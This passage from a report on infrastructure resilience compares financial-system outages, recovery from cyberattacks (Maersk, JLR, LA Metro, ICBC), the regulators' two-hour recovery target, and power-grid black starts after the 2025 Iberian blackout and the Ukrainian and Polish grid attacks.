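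The nickel market reopened after eight days, on March 16, but daily price limits were so tight that little trading took place for several more days. The hedge fund Elliott and the trading firm Jane Street sued over lost profits. The High Court dismissed both claims in November 2023, and the Court of Appeal rejected Elliott's appeal in October 2024. The FCA fined the LME £9.2 million in March 2025, three years after the halt.

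### Technical and financial failures compared

| Case | Time to resumption or reopening | Who absorbed the shock | Last known consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of New York, 1985 | About a day and a half | Federal Reserve loan | New lending policy after 6 months |
| Bank of England, 2014 | About 9 hours | Longer hours | Independent review |
| Bank of England, 2023 | About 6 hours | Spare capacity that afternoon | None beyond the day |
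| CHESS, 2024 | Next business day | Postponed settlement | Regulators' criticism in 2025 |
| TARGET, 2025 | 8 to 10 hours | Longer hours, waived penalties | Records corrected after 18 days |
| JPMorgan Chase, 2026 | Same day | Customers, who waited | None known |
| Paris sugar, 1974 | About 13 months | Market members | Court cases |
| Hong Kong futures, 1987 | 4 trading days closed | Government, banks and brokers | Levy lasting years |
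| Nasdaq Clearing, 2018 | Did not close | Other members | Fine after more than 2 years |
| LME nickel, 2022 | 8 days | Traders whose profits it cancelled | Fine after 3 years |

The technical failures ended within hours or days because nobody disputed what was owed. Once the computers worked, banks paid the original amounts, and the Fed got all of its $22.6 billion back. The clearing-house failures left a loss that someone had to bear. Nasdaq's rules already set out who would pay, and its market stayed open. In Paris, that question went to court, and the market stayed shut for more than a year.

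The table contains only famous cases, and four clearing houses over half a century are too few for a meaningful average. It does show that how quickly a service reopens can be a poor guide to when its problems end.

### Could a cyberattack turn one kind into the other?

An attack could stop a clearing house from collecting margin while prices are moving fast. Clearing houses commonly set margin to cover the losses that could build up in the two days or so needed to close a failed member's positions. Typical price moves grow with the square root of time, so an outage that adds one day multiplies the potential loss by √(3/2), an increase of about 22%, and one that adds three days increases it by about 58%. Losses in real crashes are worse than this rule suggests, because large price moves tend to follow each other.

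An attack could also create a cash shortage that central banks would struggle to relieve. Central banks lend against collateral, and banks need a working securities system to deliver it. When T2 and T2S, the Eurosystem's payment and securities settlement systems, failed together in 2025, banks had trouble delivering collateral. An attacker who disabled both systems on a day of falling prices would disrupt central bank lending as well as payments.

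Altered records would be more dangerous than missing ones. If a clearing house could not tell which positions were genuine, it might have to cancel trades, and the people who lost money would sue, as they did when nickel trades were cancelled. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an International Monetary Fund paper, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) argue that AI makes simultaneous attacks on shared software more likely. They cite the TARGET and Bank of England outages as evidence that a technical fault can spill into core markets.

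There is a good argument that none of this would happen. An outage delays payments but does not destroy wealth, and a solvent bank with good collateral can borrow until its computers work again. Exchanges can close, operators can stay open late, and regulators can waive penalties. Brokers, exchanges and clearing houses each keep records of the same trades, so an attacker would have to alter all of them consistently. None of the technical failures above caused a default, and none of the four clearing-house crises began with a computer fault. The 2023 ransomware attacks on the software company ION and the US brokerage arm of the Chinese bank ICBC disrupted clearing but did not bring down a clearing house.

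Similarly, fewer than 18% of the 3,383 major technology incidents that EU financial firms reported in 2025 affected other financial firms, according to the *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) by the EU's three financial supervisors (the ESAs). But only 10% were cybersecurity incidents, and a third of the attacks only flooded systems with traffic. The supervisors also left out the roughly 15% of incidents for which firms had not filed a final report by early February 2026, and these may include some of the hardest to resolve.

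The argument for containment is convincing for an outage that lasts a day or two and leaves the records intact, but much weaker if nobody trusts the records. Volcker told Congress that the Fed could lend to the Bank of New York because it knew the bank was reputable and held sound collateral. After an attack on the records, a central bank might not know how much a bank owed or who owned the bonds it was offering. Staff would have to find out before the close, and in 2025 the central banks spent most of a working day looking for database errors that did not exist.

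## Rebuilding computer systems after an attack

In February 2025 the euro area's central banks lost most of a working day merely because they suspected bad data. After a real attack, such suspicion is usually justified and extends beyond the data. The intruder may have changed programs, copied administrators' passwords, left a hidden way back in and damaged the backups, and may still be reading the emails in which staff discuss the repair. Engineers can check the temperature to confirm that they have fixed a cooling system, but no similar measurement can confirm that an intruder has gone.

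Continuity planners call the time needed to check systems and data once they are running again the work recovery time. In the toolkit they published in September 2026, CPMI-IOSCO reproduce the standard rule for the longest outage an operator can accept:

$$\text{maximum tolerable downtime} \;\geq\; \text{recovery time objective} + \text{work recovery time}$$

Suppose a payroll office can tolerate 48 hours of downtime and plans to have its computers running again in eight. After a power cut, an hour of checks brings the total downtime to nine hours. If an intruder has had access to the records and the checks take three days, the total is 80 hours, which is 32 hours over the limit even though the computers were running again on time.

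### Containing the attack and finding the way in

Staff must quickly stop the intruder from reaching more machines. The security company CrowdStrike found that attackers in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they entered to others, down from 48 minutes a year earlier. Adrian and colleagues cite the 29-minute average as a sign of how quickly defenders now have to act.

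Few organisations can trace an intruder in half an hour, so managers cut off healthy systems along with infected ones. The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) responded to an attack in September 2025 by "proactively shutting down our systems" (quoted in The Week, 2026), and its factories stopped. In its results for that quarter, JLR (2025) said it had initiated the stoppages itself. Shutting down healthy systems is usually the right decision, but it means that a mild intrusion can cause as wide an outage as a severe one until someone works out how severe it was.

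If an operator has divided its network into zones with guarded boundaries before an attack, it can isolate the infected zone and keep partial service running in the others.

Investigators next look for how the intruder got in, because an attacker can use the same route again after the repair. They also need to know when the intruder entered and when the intruder first altered the data, which may be weeks apart. Suppose someone breaks into a clearing house on June 1 and starts altering records on June 12, and staff notice on June 20. Every program and password on the network after June 1 is suspect, but the trading records are sound through June 11. Engineers can rebuild the programs from the suppliers' originals, load the records from June 11 and recover nine days of transactions from other sources. If they know only the date of the break-in, they have to go back to the records from May 31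 and recover 20 days.

### Choosing the last clean copy

CPMI-IOSCO call the state of the systems before the attacker tampered with them the "golden point". Engineers find it by restoring old copies and testing them. If altered records stay altered in all later copies, engineers can test the middle copy first, discard the half that cannot contain the first altered copy, and repeat. Searching 32 daily copies this way takes about five tests. If each test takes six hours, the search alone takes 30 hours.

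The search is shorter if the operator saves transactions almost as they happen in a store with no automatic connection to the main network, and often compares them with its partners' records. Frequent comparison also reveals an alteration sooner, so the last clean copy is more recent. Write-once storage protects the copies from destruction because even an administrator can't delete or change a record before a set date. But if the intruder altered a record before it reached the store, the store preserves the false version.

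Attackers also target the backups that recovery depends on. In March 2026 hackers broke into LA Metro, the Los Angeles County transit agency. According to The Jerusalem Post, the Israeli security company Gambit Security found that they had deleted databases and storage volumes and damaged the backup systems. The Record's *Iranian intelligence service behind hack of LA transit system, researchers say* quotes Gambit as saying that intruders now go "straight into the recovery layer". As a security company, Gambit has an interest in alarming forecasts, but it based its account of this attack on files and videos that the hackers left online.

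The same group deleted databases and backups at Agnik, a US company that runs a vehicle-tracking service. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Agnik told customers that it had not permanently lost a significant amount of data, so a usable copy presumably survived somewhere the hackers had not reached.

Once engineers have a clean copy, they can fix backward, which means returning the whole system to the golden point and re-entering everything that has happened since. They can also fix forward, which means correcting the damage in the live system while it keeps running. Fixing forward is much quicker if, for example, an intruder has changed 40 accounts out of two million and staff know which 40. But the operator is then running a service on machines it does not fully trust, and any altered account that staff missed may go unnoticed until a customer complains. CPMI-IOSCO consider fixing forward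 suitable only when the damage is limited or when going back is impractical.

### Rebuilding accounts and servers

Engineers usually have to rebuild the system of accounts first, because every other machine relies on it to decide who may log in. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to do this after June 27, 2017, when NotPetya, malware that Russian military hackers had aimed at Ukraine, spread into its network and wiped its computers.

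Maersk had backups of most of its individual servers, between three and seven days old. According to the journalist Andy Greenberg's reconstruction, it had no backup of its domain controllers, the servers that hold the accounts and passwords. Its roughly 150 domain controllers copied their data to each other, and the planners had not imagined losing all of them at once. NotPetya wiped every one except a server in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected from the network before the attack. The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data, so staff flew the disk to Britain, handing it to a second courier in Nigeria because nobody in the Ghana office had a British visa.

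Within about two days of the NotPetya attack, Maersk was taking some bookings through an outside platform. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 personal computers and 2,500 applications in ten days, while people moved about 80% of the usual volume by hand. Some staff worked on the software for nearly two months. Ten days was fast for a company of that size, but NotPetya spread by itself, so Maersk had no live intruder to fight, and it was lucky to find its surviving domain controller.

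Operators can avoid some of the manual work of rebuilding by keeping a machine-readable description of their servers and networks, which software can use to rebuild them automatically. Engineers call this infrastructure as code. The description needs the same protection as the backups, because any changes an attacker makes to it will be copied to every server rebuilt from it.

CPMI-IOSCO also recommend an isolated recovery environment, a separate set of working machines with no link to the damaged network or the internet. Engineers can load and test a backup there while investigators study the damaged system. If the investigation takes three days and the rebuilding four, doing them in sequence takes seven days, while overlapping them might take four or five. Less time is saved if investigators discover on the third day that the chosen backup was already infected.

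### Restoring and reconciling the data

Copying the data back takes time even when nothing goes wrong. The group that attacked LA Metro claimed to have destroyed 500 terabytes, which may be an exaggeration. Replacing that much over a 10-gigabit-per-second line would take more than four and a half days. Paying a ransom does not remove the delay. Colonial Pipeline paid $4.4 million in 2021 for a tool to unlock its files, but the tool was so slow that the company also restored from its own backups.

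Staff then have to match the restored records with those of partners. They compare balances and transactions, replay the lost transactions and track down every difference. A payment system has to match its payment instructions with the banks' records, while a clearing house must also agree on margin and collateral. This is quicker if partners have agreed in advance to share their records. The backlog, which follows the formula in the previous section, normally starts to shrink only after this step.

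### Convincing partners to reconnect

A victim can have its systems running and still be cut off, because its partners fear that malware could spread to them. CPMI-IOSCO set out five steps for reconnecting, adapted from a framework by the G7 countries' cyber experts: the victim understands what happened, restores its systems to a trusted state, gives its partners sufficient assurance, reconnects and tests the link, and then resumes business. It has to complete each step before starting the next. The third step is the hardest to speed up, because partners may want an independent security company to vouch for the victim, and few would be available after many simultaneous attacks.

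ION Cleared Derivatives makes software that brokers use to process futures and options trades. A ransomware attack on January 31, 2023 affected 42 of its clients, some of which had to process trades by hand. ION brought the first clients back online after about a week. The attackers had not touched the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, but some brokers could not send it accurate figures, so it suspended its weekly report on who holds which futures. The CFTC resumed the report on February 24 and was still publishing the missing editions in March, about six weeks after the attack.

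ICBC Financial Services, the New York brokerage arm of the Chinese bank ICBC, clears trades in US government bonds. After ransomware struck it on November 8, 2023, it isolated its own systems, and BNY Mellon, the bank that settled its trades, cut its electronic connection to the brokerage. Someone carried settlement details across Manhattan on a USB stick. The brokerage finished that day's bond trades and the next day's lending by hand, but for a time it owed BNY Mellon $9 billion, and its parent had to add capital to cover the debt. BNY Mellon wanted assurance from outside specialists before restoring the connection.

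BNY Mellon is the successor of the Bank of New York, which needed the Fed's loan in 1985. The debts arose in a similar way both times, because bonds and cash stopped moving together. In 2023 the brokerage had a rich parent company that could pay within a day or so. A clearing house that disconnects a member has a similar problem, because the member still owes margin. CPMI-IOSCO advise arranging another way to tell the member what it owes and collect the payment, so that a solvent firm does not default just because its computers are off.

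### A backup site built on different technology

An ordinary standby site usually runs the same software as the main site, so it has the same flaws. A non-similar facility is a backup site that performs the same core functions on different technology. Ideally, it uses different hardware suppliers, different operating systems, and a different service for directing customers' computers to it.

If an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking into each of two sites in a given year, and the break-ins are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If the sites share every weakness, the chance is 5%. For real sites, it is somewhere in between, partly because the same administrators often look after both.

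The backup site's data also have to be independent, since copying from the main site would bring over false records. CPMI-IOSCO suggest that banks and brokers send each transaction separately to both sites, and that the operator install devices that physically allow data to travel in only one direction, so that an intruder in the main site cannot reach the backup. The backup then has its own clean history and can restart without a search for the last point before the data were corrupted.

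A non-similar facility is the most convincing technical route to a two-hour recovery from an attack on the data, but it may handle only the critical work. It also costs more, and staff have to configure, patch and test two different systems, which creates more chances for mistakes like the one that delayed the Tokyo Stock Exchange's failover in 2020. CPMI-IOSCO accept that the added complexity can undermine the resilience the facility is meant to provide. Nor does it protect against a false instruction sent through a member's hacked account, because both sites will accept it as genuine.

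### The two-hour target and safe resumption

The steps so far take days in most real attacks, but the international target for financial market infrastructures is to resume operations within two hours. When CPMI and IOSCO applied that target to cyberattacks in June 2016, industry sources told the magazine Risk that parts of the guidance would be difficult and even dangerous to follow (*Experts question CPMI-Iosco cyber guidance*). Their main worry was that restarting quickly after an attack could be counterproductive. A two-hour deadline puts managers under pressure to reopen before anyone knows whether the attacker has left.

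The regulators' guidance tells an infrastructure not to restart within two hours if doing so would increase the danger to itself or others. The regulators also gave infrastructures 12 months to draw up concrete plans for meeting the two-hour target, implicitly admitting that many could not yet meet it.

Ten years later CPMI-IOSCO themselves warn, as the critics did, that an infrastructure that simply resumes within two hours may be returning to "the same vulnerable state in which the attack occurred". Their conditions for a safe restart include completely removing the cause of the incident, checking that the restored systems work and the data are intact, and confirming, with help from a trusted third party, that the infection has not spread to partners. They advise restarting in isolation and reconnecting partners afterwards. They also want infrastructures to write playbooks, coordinated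 with their partners, for attacks in which they cannot meet the two-hour target.

The choice between a quick restart and a safe one can be put roughly in numbers. Let C be the time that further checks would take, p the probability that an attacker who is still inside will bring the system down again, and R the length of that second outage. If the checks would certainly find the attacker, they shorten the expected total outage whenever

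$$C < pR$$

If checks take a day and a second outage would last ten days, checking is worthwhile when p, the chance that skipping the checks leads to a second outage, is above 10%. After a confirmed break-in through an unknown route, it would be hard to argue that p is lower. But this calculation gives every hour equal weight, and for a payment system the last hour before the close matters far more than one in the middle of the night. A manager might reasonably reopen for two hours to finish the day's settlement, then shut down again to investigate.

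The regulators are probably right that, without a strict target, few infrastructures would have paid for a second site on different technology. The critics are right that, on the day of an attack, restarting the damaged system to meet the target could be worse than missing it. The two positions are compatible if the two-hour target applies to moving core functions to clean machines and there is no deadline for repairing the original system.

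### How long the rebuilding took

The carmaker JLR is not critical infrastructure, but its recovery from a cyberattack is unusually well documented. Its factories stopped on September 1, 2025. In its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025), dated September 23, JLR extended the pause to October 1 while it worked out a timetable for restarting. Two days later, it had more computing capacity for processing invoices, and the warehouse that sends spare parts to dealers around the world was returning to full operation, according to a later statement with the same title. JLR restored these functions early because it owed its suppliers money and customers' cars were waiting for repair.

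JLR (2025) announced on October 7 the order in which its factories would restart. Engine and battery plants would start the next day, along with body-panel pressing and the paint shop at Solihull. Car assembly in Slovakia and at Solihull was to follow that week. JLR was also only just restoring automated payments to suppliers after weeks of paying by hand. It offered important suppliers most of their money soon after placing each order, instead of the usual 60 days after the invoice, because a restarted factory is of little use if its suppliers have run out of cash.

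Production returned to normal only by mid-November, about 11 weeks after it stopped, according to JLR (2026). Deliveries to dealers from October to December were still 43.3% lower than a year earlier, partly because new cars take time to reach showrooms around the world. They rose by 61.1% in the next quarter, as JLR (2026) reported in April. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that grades cyber incidents, estimated that the attack cost the UK £1.9 billion and affected about 5,000 businesses, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*. The Centre estimated that full recovery would come in January 2026, which fits the delivery figures better than mid-November does.

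LA Metro detected an intruder in its computer systems on March 16, 2026, but trains and buses kept running. The agency cut staff off from many systems. Station screens showed no arrival times, and passengers had trouble adding money to their travel cards, according to ABC7's *LA Metro limits access to computer systems after detecting 'unauthorized activity'*. Four weeks later the agency was still working through about 1,400 servers, checking each one before switching it back on, according to Security Magazine's *Pro-Iranian Actor Claims L.A. Metro Cyberattack* (2026), which cites the Los Angeles Times. If a specialist needs four hours for each server, the job takes 5,600 hours, or four weeks for 20 specialists working ten hours every day.

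The investigation was still open in late May, and LA Metro had announced no date for full recovery, according to *The Los Angeles Metro's internal systems have experienced a security incident*, a summary by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The hackers had also reached a live display of a rail yard, but there is no evidence that they tampered with it, according to The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers reached LA Metro’s rail-yard control display in March*. The case is therefore an example of slow recovery in office systems, and it can't be used to estimate how long checking a railway's controls would take.

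San Francisco's transit agency recovered more easily than LA Metro from a ransomware attack in November 2016. The ransomware disabled its ticket machines and, according to documents described by Fortune (2016), also reached payroll and email systems. The agency let people ride free for a weekend and had the machines working again in about two days. It could restore most computers from backups because the attacker had not destroyed them, whereas LA Metro's attackers deliberately targeted backups.

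| Attack | First service | Full recovery |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco transit, 2016 | Trains never stopped; ticket machines in about 2 days | Within days for most computers |
| Maersk, 2017 | Some bookings in about 2 days | 10 days for most machines, about 2 months for the rest |
| ION, 2023 | First clients in about a week | About 6 weeks, counting the delayed US reports |
| ICBC Financial Services, 2023 | Existing trades by hand within a day | No date announced |
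| JLR, 2025 | Spare parts after 24 days, engines after 37 | About 11 weeks for production, longer for deliveries |
| LA Metro, 2026 | Trains never stopped | More than 10 weeks |

Some service returned fastest where people could do the work by hand or with an outside system. Among the victims with known recovery dates, only San Francisco was fully back in less than six weeks. LA Metro is the only one of the six where investigators have found any use of AI, and that use was slight. *The LA Metro Attack Wasn't Hacktivism* (Paganini, 2026) reports that a video released by the hackers briefly showed them asking ChatGPT to help correct a script used elsewhere in the same campaign. The times in the table therefore mostly reflect what human attackers can do to one victim at a time.

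### What surveys report

Surveys should give a fairer picture of recovery times than famous attacks, which are unusually bad, but they measure different things. The British government's annual Cyber Security Breaches Survey uses a random sample of businesses and finds that the great majority of those with a breach were back to normal within a day. Most of those breaches are fraudulent emails that somebody spotted, so the result says little about how long it takes to rebuild a network. Academic research has concentrated on health care. Hannah Neprash and colleagues counted 374 ransomware attacks on US health-care providers from 2016 to 2021 and found disruption lasting more than two weeks in about 9% of them.

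The most complete data on the spread of recovery times come from companies that sell cybersecurity products. Sophos commissions the research firm Vanson Bourne to survey IT managers at organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees that were hit by ransomware in the previous year. In the 2024 survey, 35% of organisations had fully recovered within a week and 34% had needed more than a month. In the 2025 survey of 3,400 managers in 17 countries, 53% had recovered within a week and 18% had needed more than a month.

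Part of this apparently large improvement came from better prevention, since attackers managed to lock data in only 50% of the 2025 cases, down from 70% the year before. The surveys don't show how much faster a badly damaged victim recovers. They also relied on managers' own judgment of what counted as full recovery, and they left out companies that went bankrupt after an attack.

Coveware, which negotiates with ransomware gangs for victims, reported average interruptions of about three weeks from late 2020 to mid-2022. Its figures cover only its own clients, who hired a negotiator because they were in serious trouble. Sophos's sample includes many organisations in less trouble, which probably explains much of the difference between the two companies' figures. Coveware's three weeks is the better starting point for an organisation whose data the attackers have locked or wiped. It is about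 250 times the two-hour recovery time that regulators expect of a clearing house.

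## Restarting a power grid and replacing damaged equipment

Rebuilding an organisation's computers after an attack usually takes days or weeks, but engineers have often restored power across a blacked-out country in less than a day, because the power stations and lines were intact and only needed restarting in the right order. Replacing large transformers that have burned out can take years.

### Why a dead grid cannot simply be switched on

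Grids store very little electricity, so generators have to produce what customers are using at every moment. Engineers read the balance from the frequency. In Europe the large generators turn in step and produce 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz (Hz). When customers draw more power than the generators produce, the machines slow down and the frequency changes at a rate of

$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{f_0 \, \Delta P}{2HS}$$

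where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP the shortfall in power, S the combined capacity of the running generators, and H the number of seconds for which they could supply full power from their spinning motion alone. At around 47.5 Hz, power stations start disconnecting to protect themselves.

Suppose 500 megawatts (MW) of generators are running after a blackout, their inertia constant H is 4 seconds, and operators reconnect a town that uses 50 MW. The grid's frequency starts falling from 50 Hz at 50 × 50 / (2 × 4 × 500) = 0.625 Hz a second. Unless the generators raise their output, the frequency reaches 47.5 Hz in four seconds and the grid collapses again. With 300,000 MW of generators running, the same town would lower the frequency by only about 0.001 Hz a second. Operators therefore start with small blocks of customers. A returning town also draws more power than it did before the blackout,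 because its refrigerators, pumps and heaters all start at once.

Most power stations also need electricity before they can make any. A coal or gas station has to run its pumps, fans and control systems first, and it normally takes that power from the grid.

### The steps of a black start

When the whole grid is dead, operators begin with the few stations that can start by themselves:

1. Operators work out which parts of the grid are dead and open the circuit breakers, the large switches at substations, so that customers don't all reconnect at once.
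2. Staff start the stations that need no outside power. A hydroelectric station needs only enough electricity to open its water gates and magnetise its generator, which batteries or a small diesel engine can supply.
3. Operators energise a corridor of lines from that station to a larger one, which can then start its pumps and fans. A long line that carries little power pushes the voltage up, so they have to hold it down.
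4. They connect small blocks of customers and raise generation to match, which creates a working island.
5. They join the islands. They must first match the frequency, voltage and timing on both sides, because joining islands that are out of step can wreck generators.
6. They use the larger grid to start the remaining stations and reconnect everyone else.

If a neighbouring country still has power, operators can also restore power from the border inwards. This is usually easier because the neighbour's grid is big enough to hold the frequency steady.

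Operators have limited time to restart the grid because substation switches and control equipment run on batteries during a blackout, often for about eight hours. Once the batteries run out, someone has to drive to the substation. Black-start generators, which can start without power from the grid, can also fail. During the February 2021 freeze, Texas came within minutes of a total blackout, and the Wall Street Journal reported that nine of the state's 13 main black-start generators had trouble.

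### The Iberian blackout of April 28, 2025

In the 2025 blackout, Spain and Portugal lost their entire mainland supply at 12:33 p.m., 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, according to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025). More than 50 million people lost electricity. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, who published their final report in March 2026.

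The panel blamed rising voltage but found no single cause. Grids keep voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of the flow that maintains electric and magnetic fields and does no useful work. Shortly after noon, operators calmed two episodes of unstable power flow by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but these steps raised the voltage. Wind and solar plants that had been absorbing reactive power then began to disconnect, and each loss pushed the voltage higher and caused more disconnections. The grid lost more than 2,500 MW of generation in about 78 seconds, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026).

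Spain had equipment that could have absorbed more reactive power, but ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) shows that only about 58% of that equipment's capacity was connected at 12:32, and operators had to switch in the rest manually. The emergency systems disconnected customers as designed, but they were designed for a shortage of power, not for excessive voltage. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, ruled out a cyberattack the next day, and a government inquiry in June also found a technical cause, according to *Blackout in Spain*.

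*Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) describes two restart strategies. Spain first took power from France and Morocco, then added black-start stations. Portugal borders only Spain, so it had to begin with two stations of its own, the Tapada do Outeiro gas plant and the Castelo de Bode dam. Both failed at first. The times below come mainly from ENTSO-E (2025) and Red Eléctrica (2025).

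| Time | Since the collapse | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:43 | 10 min | France energises the first Spanish substation |
| 13:04 | 31 min | Morocco's link to Spain is live |
| 13:35 | 1 h 02 min | Second French link is live |
| 15:30 | About 3 h | Eight black-start islands are working in Spain |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | 3 h 38 min and 4 h 53 min | Portugal's two stations start |
| 18:36 | 6 h 03 min | First line between Spain and Portugal is live |
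| 22:55 | 10 h 22 min | Spain has 55% of its supply back |
| 00:22 | 11 h 49 min | Portugal's transmission grid is complete |
| 04:00 | 15 h 27 min | Spain's transmission grid is complete |
| 07:00 | 18 h 27 min | 99.95% of Spanish demand is back |

Some people still had no power after the transmission grid was restored. At 4 a.m., operators had restored 87.37% of mainland Spanish demand, according to Primicias' *Apagón en España* (2025). Red Eléctrica, the grid operator, had also underestimated the recovery time. At about 2:30 p.m. on the day of the blackout, it expected full recovery in six to ten hours, according to 10minhotel's *España intenta recuperarse tras un apagón histórico* (2025). Full recovery took about 16½ hours.

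Several regional black starts failed, including those in Galicia, Cantabria and Andalusia, and operators had to bring power in from neighbouring areas. Some self-starting stations did not start. Small solar installations, which operators could not monitor or control, destabilised the power islands by feeding in power at the wrong time. Distribution companies and power stations also lost their voice links, although the transmission operators kept theirs. The panel recommended realistic black-start tests every three years and at least 24 hours of voice and data links that don't depend on public networks.

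Despite these problems, the restart was fast. Spain as a whole would have easily met the British standard of restoring 60% of demand within 24 hours. If supply returned evenly between the published figures, Spain lost the equivalent of about nine hours of full national supply. For 50 million people, that is roughly 450 million person-hours without power, less than 3% of the 16.8 billion GovAI estimates for a $100 billion grid attack. An attack on that scale would have to be far worse than this blackout, which was Europe's most severe in more than 20 years.

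### Phones, payments and deaths

Portuguese mobile masts have batteries that last two to eight hours, according to INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*, so many ran out during the Iberian blackout before power returned. *From Vulnerability to Resilience* (Kehoe, 2025) found that one Portuguese operator with strong backup power greatly reduced its outages, while another with little backup suffered a widespread collapse. The emergency number 112 was hard to reach from fixed lines but worked wherever at least one mobile network did, according to Lusa's *Anacom calls for better public warning in future blackouts* (2025). Days later, the Spanish company Telefónica was still at 95% of its mobile capacity, according to TelecomTV's *Iberian outage highlights power security challenges for network operators*.

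*The impact of the 28 April 2025 blackout on Spain's payment systems* (Cremades, Esandi and Pérez, 2025), written for the Bank of Spain, reports that card transactions in Spain fell by about 55% and payments through the phone service Bizum by more than 75%. The interbank systems kept running on backup power. Most of the drop occurred because shops had closed or customers had no connection. Card terminals typically have about a day of battery life, and some large stores with generators authorised cards offline. Fewer than 4% of cash machines had another source of power. In many areas, communications did not return until two hours after electricity did, so payments took longer to recover than power.

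The railways stopped, and between 30,000 and 35,000 passengers had to leave stranded trains, according to Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout*.

Officials attributed eight deaths to the blackout, seven in Spain and one in Portugal. Four resulted from hazards of makeshift lighting, heating or power, such as fires and carbon monoxide poisoning. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) compared total deaths with the number its models predicted for a normal week. It estimated 167 extra deaths in Spain on the day of the blackout and the two days after, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. Women aged 85 and over accounted for most of them. The paper found no clear excess in Portugal.

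In *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) estimated a similar 147 excess deaths for Spain, but their range of −35 to 330 includes zero. Over the full week, Konstantinoudis and Riou no longer found a clear excess, perhaps because some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. The true toll is therefore uncertain but probably well above eight. The weather was mild, and an outage of the same length during a heatwave or hard frost could kill many more people.

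### Ukraine, 2015 and 2016

The operators in Spain and Portugal faced no attacker and had working control systems, whereas in Ukraine attackers used the control systems to cause the blackout.

On December 23, 2015, intruders who had spent months inside the networks of three Ukrainian power distribution companies took over their control systems and opened breakers at about 30 substations. They also wiped computers, corrupted the devices that link substations to control rooms, and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers couldn't report the outage. Crews ended the six-hour blackout by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. Johansmeyer cites this blackout as a sign of how reversible cyberattacks are, but more than two months later the control centres were still not fully working, and staff had to operate many breakers by hand.

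On December 17, 2016, malware known as Industroyer or CrashOverride opened the breakers at one transmission substation near Kyiv and cut off about a fifth of the city's electricity. Staff switched to manual control and restored power in about 75 minutes.

Joe Slowik, then at the industrial security company Dragos, concluded in 2019 that the attackers had expected workers to restore power quickly by hand. The attackers had also tried to disable protective relays, the devices that disconnect a line when the current becomes dangerous. If that had worked, workers would have reconnected unprotected lines, and a surge could have damaged the equipment. This part of the attack failed because of programming mistakes. If Slowik is right, those mistakes help explain why the outage was short.

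### Poland, December 2025

On December 29, 2025, during freezing weather and snowstorms, hackers attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national cyber response team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

The farms' internet-facing security devices accepted passwords without a second check, and much of the equipment behind them still had default passwords. The attackers made some controllers restart endlessly by loading corrupted software onto them, and they deleted all the files on others. They gave some devices unreachable network addresses to slow the repair. They had automated at least part of the work, since the damage moved through devices in the order of their network addresses. CERT Polska suspects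 that the attackers used a language model to write part of a program that wiped files at the manufacturer.

Grid companies lost remote control of the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. Even if all 30 had stopped, the Polish grid would have remained stable. At the large heating plant, security software blocked the wiping program, although intruders had first entered the network at least seven months earlier.

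A further attack came to light only in August 2026. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), the attackers shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system at a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. The operators reacted quickly, the outage was short, and no customer lost heat. The attackers had come in through a private mobile network that let any device communicate with any other, a setting that CERT Polska found to be common in Poland. Investigators took more than three months to work out how the attackers had got in, long after the plant was running again.

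CERT Polska links the attackers to Russia's domestic security service. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security companies ESET and Dragos instead suspect Sandworm, the military intelligence unit behind the Ukrainian blackouts.

### How much manual control is left

Manual control shortened both Ukrainian blackouts because the crews could reach the breakers, knew how to operate them, and had relatively few to close. Crews can still operate most modern breakers on site, but the people to do this are scarce.

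During the 2025 restart, Red Eléctrica's staff carried out more than 7,000 switching operations remotely, about 450 an hour until the transmission grid was restored (Red Eléctrica, 2026). If a crew could do four an hour by hand, matching that pace would take more than 110 crews working without a break, not counting driving between substations. The crews would also have to act in the right order while some of the people directing them had no working phones. A manual restart of Spain's grid would therefore probably take days, even if no equipment were damaged.

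Rooftop solar makes a manual restart even harder because crews can't switch off a million rooftop systems by hand. In 2019, the US Congress ordered a study of whether to put human-operated controls back at the most critical points of the grid, an idea the bill's sponsors took from Ukraine. The Polish farms show a cheaper kind of protection. Their generators kept running as they were when the controllers failed, and a grid with more equipment like this would have less to restart.

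### When transformers have to be replaced

Large transformers raise the voltage of electricity for long-distance transport and lower it near customers. They can weigh several hundred tonnes, and manufacturers build most of them to order because voltages and dimensions differ from site to site. In 2024 the National Infrastructure Advisory Council (NIAC), which advises the US president, reported that the average wait for a transformer had risen from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks, and that the largest took 80 to 210 weeks. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average at 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025, and at 144 weeks for those that connect power stations to the grid. About four in five large transformers in the United States are imports.

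The US has roughly 2,000 transformers at the highest voltages. They make up less than 3% of the transformers in US substations but carry 60% to 70% of the country's electricity, according to a 2014 Congressional Research Service report. That year the Wall Street Journal described an unpublished federal simulation in which losing nine key substations on a hot summer day blacked out the whole country. The simulation assumed that all nine failed together, and the grid has changed since.

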